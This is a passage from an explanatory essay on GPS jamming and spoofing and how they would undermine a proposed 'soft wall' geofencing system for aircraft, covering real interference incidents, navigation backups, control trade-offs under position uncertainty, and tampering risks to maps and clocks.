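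Interference also occurs far from any war. On 9 November 2026, it disrupted GPS over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports around 50 affected aircraft, while UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites another analyst's count of 80. Seven flights bound for Amsterdam reported trouble, and all landed safely. In May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico during military jamming, killing four people. The Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation.

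### What false positions did to working aircraft

The errors can reach hundreds of kilometres. In May 2026, a Royal Air Force aircraft carrying Britain's defence secretary over Estonia began to broadcast a position 300 km away, above a lake near St Petersburg. A Gazeta reports that more than a hundred passenger aircraft broadcast false positions that day. Many false positions are fixed at one place, often an airport. Others move in circles or follow a path that an aircraft could have flown.

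Of the systems in service, terrain warning is the most like a soft wall, because it compares the aircraft's position with a stored map. Spoofing corrupts the GPS altitude it relies on, and has set off alarms telling crews to pull up when their aircraft were at safe heights. One air traffic control centre logged 2,021 reports of interference between January and July 2024, including 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs without clearance. Pilots told Hunt that they sometimes have to silence the alarms with a switch, but a crew could not switch off Lee's wall.

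OPSGROUP found that spoofing also caused aircraft leaving airports in Cyprus, Israel and Lebanon to stray regularly from their departure routes, sometimes towards danger areas or restricted airspace, and often without the crew noticing. A soft wall is meant to keep aircraft out of such airspace, but one using the same false position might have let them in.

A receiver may keep false satellite data in its memory after spoofing ends, appear to recover, and go wrong again hours later. OPSGROUP suspects that this happened on a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024. The aircraft was spoofed early in the flight, and its recorded track was erratic all the way to the United States. Newark's airport is about 14 km from lower Manhattan, one of the places Lee wanted to protect. A soft wall there could not have relied on that receiver, even though the nearest known spoofing was thousands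 of kilometres away.

### A wall that acts in the wrong place

The airliner from the earlier examples flies at 130 m/s and needs 3.7 km for its backup turn. If a false signal places it inside a no-fly zone while it is on an approved route 50 km away, the margin in the blending formula becomes negative, and the software's share of control jumps from almost nothing to 100%. Lee's gradual push never happens, because the calculated position jumps into the zone instead of approaching it. The airliner banks away from its route whatever the pilot does.

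When an aircraft is really approaching a wall, turning away increases the margin, but if the false position stays fixed inside the zone, no turn can restore the margin, and the software keeps control. IATA found that receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover. In half an hour, an aircraft whose backup is a half-turn would fly more than 200 km in the wrong direction. An aircraft whose backup is to circle continuously would complete ten laps, and a 20 m/s wind would carry it 36 km, perhaps towards high ground or into the real no-fly zone.

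The opposite error can let an aircraft into the zone. Suppose the airliner is flying straight at the zone and its calculated position is 2 km farther from it than the true position. The software takes full control when it calculates that 3.7 km remain, but the true distance is 1.7 km. The turn then carries the aircraft 2 km into the zone before it flies parallel to the boundary.

A designer can allow for a 2 km error by moving the wall out by 2 km, but this closes legal airspace. Around a circular zone with a radius of 5 km, it nearly doubles the closed area, from 79 to 154 square kilometres. No practical margin can cover an error of 300 km.

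A crew would notice at once if the wall turned them away from an approved route, but they might never notice if it failed to block forbidden airspace, because an honest crew that knows its position has no reason to test it. A lost crew needs the wall, but the wall's map may be wrong for the same reason the crew is lost. This weakens the most ordinary benefit of a soft wall, turning back pilots who stray by mistake.

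### Other ways to find the position

Inertial navigation needs no signal from outside. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. No radio transmitter can replace those measurements, but small errors in them also add up. If an accelerometer is wrong by one ten-thousandth of g, the calculated position is off by about 2 m after one minute and 170 m after ten. Over several hours the error grows in a more complicated way. For illustration, we can assume that it grows by an average of 2 km an hour.

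At that rate, inertial navigation is a good defence against interference that starts shortly before the aircraft reaches a zone. Ten minutes without GPS would add only about 300 m of error, but after a long ocean crossing without it, the error could be several times the distance the airliner needs to turn.

Many newer airliners have hybrid units, which use GPS to correct the drift. This makes them more accurate in normal use, but a false GPS position can make their position wrong too. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) notes that software combining several sources can also misinterpret the conflict between them. According to OPSGROUP, hybrid units still calculate a purely inertial position. A soft wall should use that one, though it will also be wrong if the starting position is wrong. Crews set the starting position on the ground, where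 281 of the aircraft in the control centre's reports encountered spoofing.

Ground beacons can correct the drift. An aircraft measures its distance from two stations, which places it at one of the two points where two circles cross, and uses other information to determine which. Murphy describes work on a standard that would let such beacons support flights needing an accuracy of 0.3 nautical miles, or about 560 m.

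Beacons are less independent of GPS than they seem, because the flight computer chooses them by looking for stations near its calculated position. If that position is false, the computer can reject the real stations as too far away. The FAA's manual for pilots has a similar warning about automatic tuning. A soft wall could avoid this by choosing beacons from the inertial position. But beacons are also radio transmitters, and Murphy lists them as possible targets of an attack.

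They also cost money to keep, and some airports have come to rely on satellites. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia in April 2024 after interference prevented two aircraft from landing. Pravda Ukrainy's *Thousands of passenger flight signals jammed over war zones in Ukraine* reports that flights resumed in June, once the airport had equipment that worked without GPS.

Comparing sources catches crude errors. No airliner can travel 300 km in a few seconds, and EASA finds spoofing in its tracking data by looking for impossible speeds. A slowly growing error is harder to catch, because the check has to tolerate the ordinary disagreement between sources. After the inertial position has drifted for three hours at 2 km an hour, the check must accept a difference of 6 km, which is more than the 3.7 km the airliner needs to turn.

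Adding navigation sources doesn't help much if they share the same error. A GPS receiver and a hybrid inertial unit that has taken corrections from it can outvote a pure inertial unit that is right. Receivers also compare satellites, but that test is designed to detect a single faulty satellite and can pass a set of false signals that agree. Murphy describes the effectiveness of existing cross-checks against spoofing as "unquantified".

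Europe's Galileo satellites transmit a cryptographic code that lets a suitable receiver check that the navigation message is genuine. Airliners will need new receivers to use it, and Murphy expected the first certifiable standard for the next generation of receivers in early 2027. Authentication makes false signals easier to reject, but it can't restore real ones that a jammer has blocked. A genuine message also doesn't prove that the signal came straight from the satellite, so the receiver still needs other checks.

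### Releasing control or holding it

On some flights the aircraft's position will remain in doubt despite all these defences. The designer then faces the dilemma already described for sensors that disagree. If the system releases control, attackers can get past the wall just by creating doubt, which is easier than creating a convincing false position. If it keeps control, it may overrule an honest crew.

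At 900 affected flights a day, there would be about 6.6 million in 20 years, nearly all with honest crews. Suppose one of them carries an attacker, holding control saves 1,000 people on that flight, and a fatal mistake kills 150, as in the earlier calculation. Holding control then saves lives overall only if it causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million of the honest flights. If only one in a hundred of those flights comes close enough to a zone for the wall to act, the limit rises to one in 10,000 of those that do.

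By that calculation, a wall should release control when its navigation data is in doubt, unless holding control is very safe. But the calculation leaves out attackers who would cause the doubt on purpose. A wall that released control would still stop many lost pilots, and perhaps a disturbed pilot who had no equipment for interfering with navigation signals. On a route where the military was already jamming GPS, even that pilot might get through.

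A compromise is to let the wall's caution grow with the uncertainty. Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues' method, described earlier, tests every position where the aircraft might be. With the assumed drift of 2 km an hour, an airliner flying straight at the zone would lose control to the software at these distances:

| Time since the last trusted position | Possible error | Distance at which the software takes full control |
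|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3 km | 4.0 km |
| 1 hour | 2 km | 5.7 km |
| 3 hours | 6 km | 9.7 km |
| 7 hours | 14 km | 17.7 km |

The method keeps attackers out by closing more and more airspace to other flights. After seven hours, the software could not rule out that an airliner landing at Newark was over lower Manhattan. It would turn the flight away from Newark unless beacons had supplied a new position.

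The designer could limit this by releasing control once the possible error passed, say, 5 km. An attacker would then have to keep the position in doubt for two and a half hours, which is much harder than disrupting it briefly. An honest crew would regain control eventually, but perhaps not before it needed to land. Such a limit seems better than releasing control at the first disagreement or holding it indefinitely, but long flights through the worst regions would often exceed it without any attacker on board.

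In his interview with Salon, Lee proposed switching to backups such as the gyroscopes. This works best against jamming, because the receiver can detect that it has lost the signal. Signal loss accounted for 72% of the affected flights in Boeing's data. When the position is false, the system must first detect the error, and by then the backups may contain it too. Switching to backups therefore shortens the periods when the aircraft's position is in doubt, but the designer still has to choose what happens when the backups disagree or drift too far.

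Lee's design also gives up two checks that crews use today. In the control centre's reports, 382 aircraft needed controllers to guide them by radar because they could not navigate on their own. The soft wall has no radio link, so it can't receive a radar position from controllers. Pilots can also check their position by looking out of the window, but the design doesn't let them correct the wall's map. There are good security reasons for both choices, but they leave the software with less information than the pilots it overrides.

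### Tampering without a radio link

Lee's wall would take no commands from the ground, but it could still be attacked through its GPS receiver. Anyone who can feed the receiver a false position by radio can change what the wall does without touching its software. The wall would also make false positions more dangerous. Today a crew can disconnect an autopilot that is following a false position, but a soft wall could turn the aircraft against the crew's wishes. A system meant to protect the aircraft from people on board could therefore give outsiders some influence over it.

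Leaving out the link would still prevent anyone from sending a command to a whole fleet in flight, and an attacker would need to be within radio range or have access to the aircraft or its data. But the authorities could not correct a bad map until the aircraft landed.

Aircraft would receive maps and software on the ground, through maintenance equipment and the companies that supply the files. A false boundary in a shared database could affect hundreds of aircraft on the same day. A digital signature lets the aircraft reject a file altered after approval, but it can't detect a mistake made before approval or stop a dishonest employee who has authority to sign. A second team could compare each new map with the official list of zones. Software needs closer checking than maps, because an altered program could ignore a correct map.

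A soft wall also needs the correct date, because temporary zones start and end. With the wrong date, it could enforce an expired zone or fail to enforce a current one. About 8,000 of the flights in Boeing's data had a date or time error. Murphy notes that many aircraft functions, including data loading, use GPS time without checking it against another clock. A soft wall would need its own clock that a satellite signal could not suddenly reset by years.

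Crews must be able to cut power to equipment that overheats or catches fire, so they could also switch off a wall housed in a separate unit. If the wall ran inside the flight-control computers instead, an attacker who cut power to those computers would also lose normal control of the aircraft. That would protect the wall better, but it would put the new software among the programs that every flight depends on, where a fault could do the most harm.
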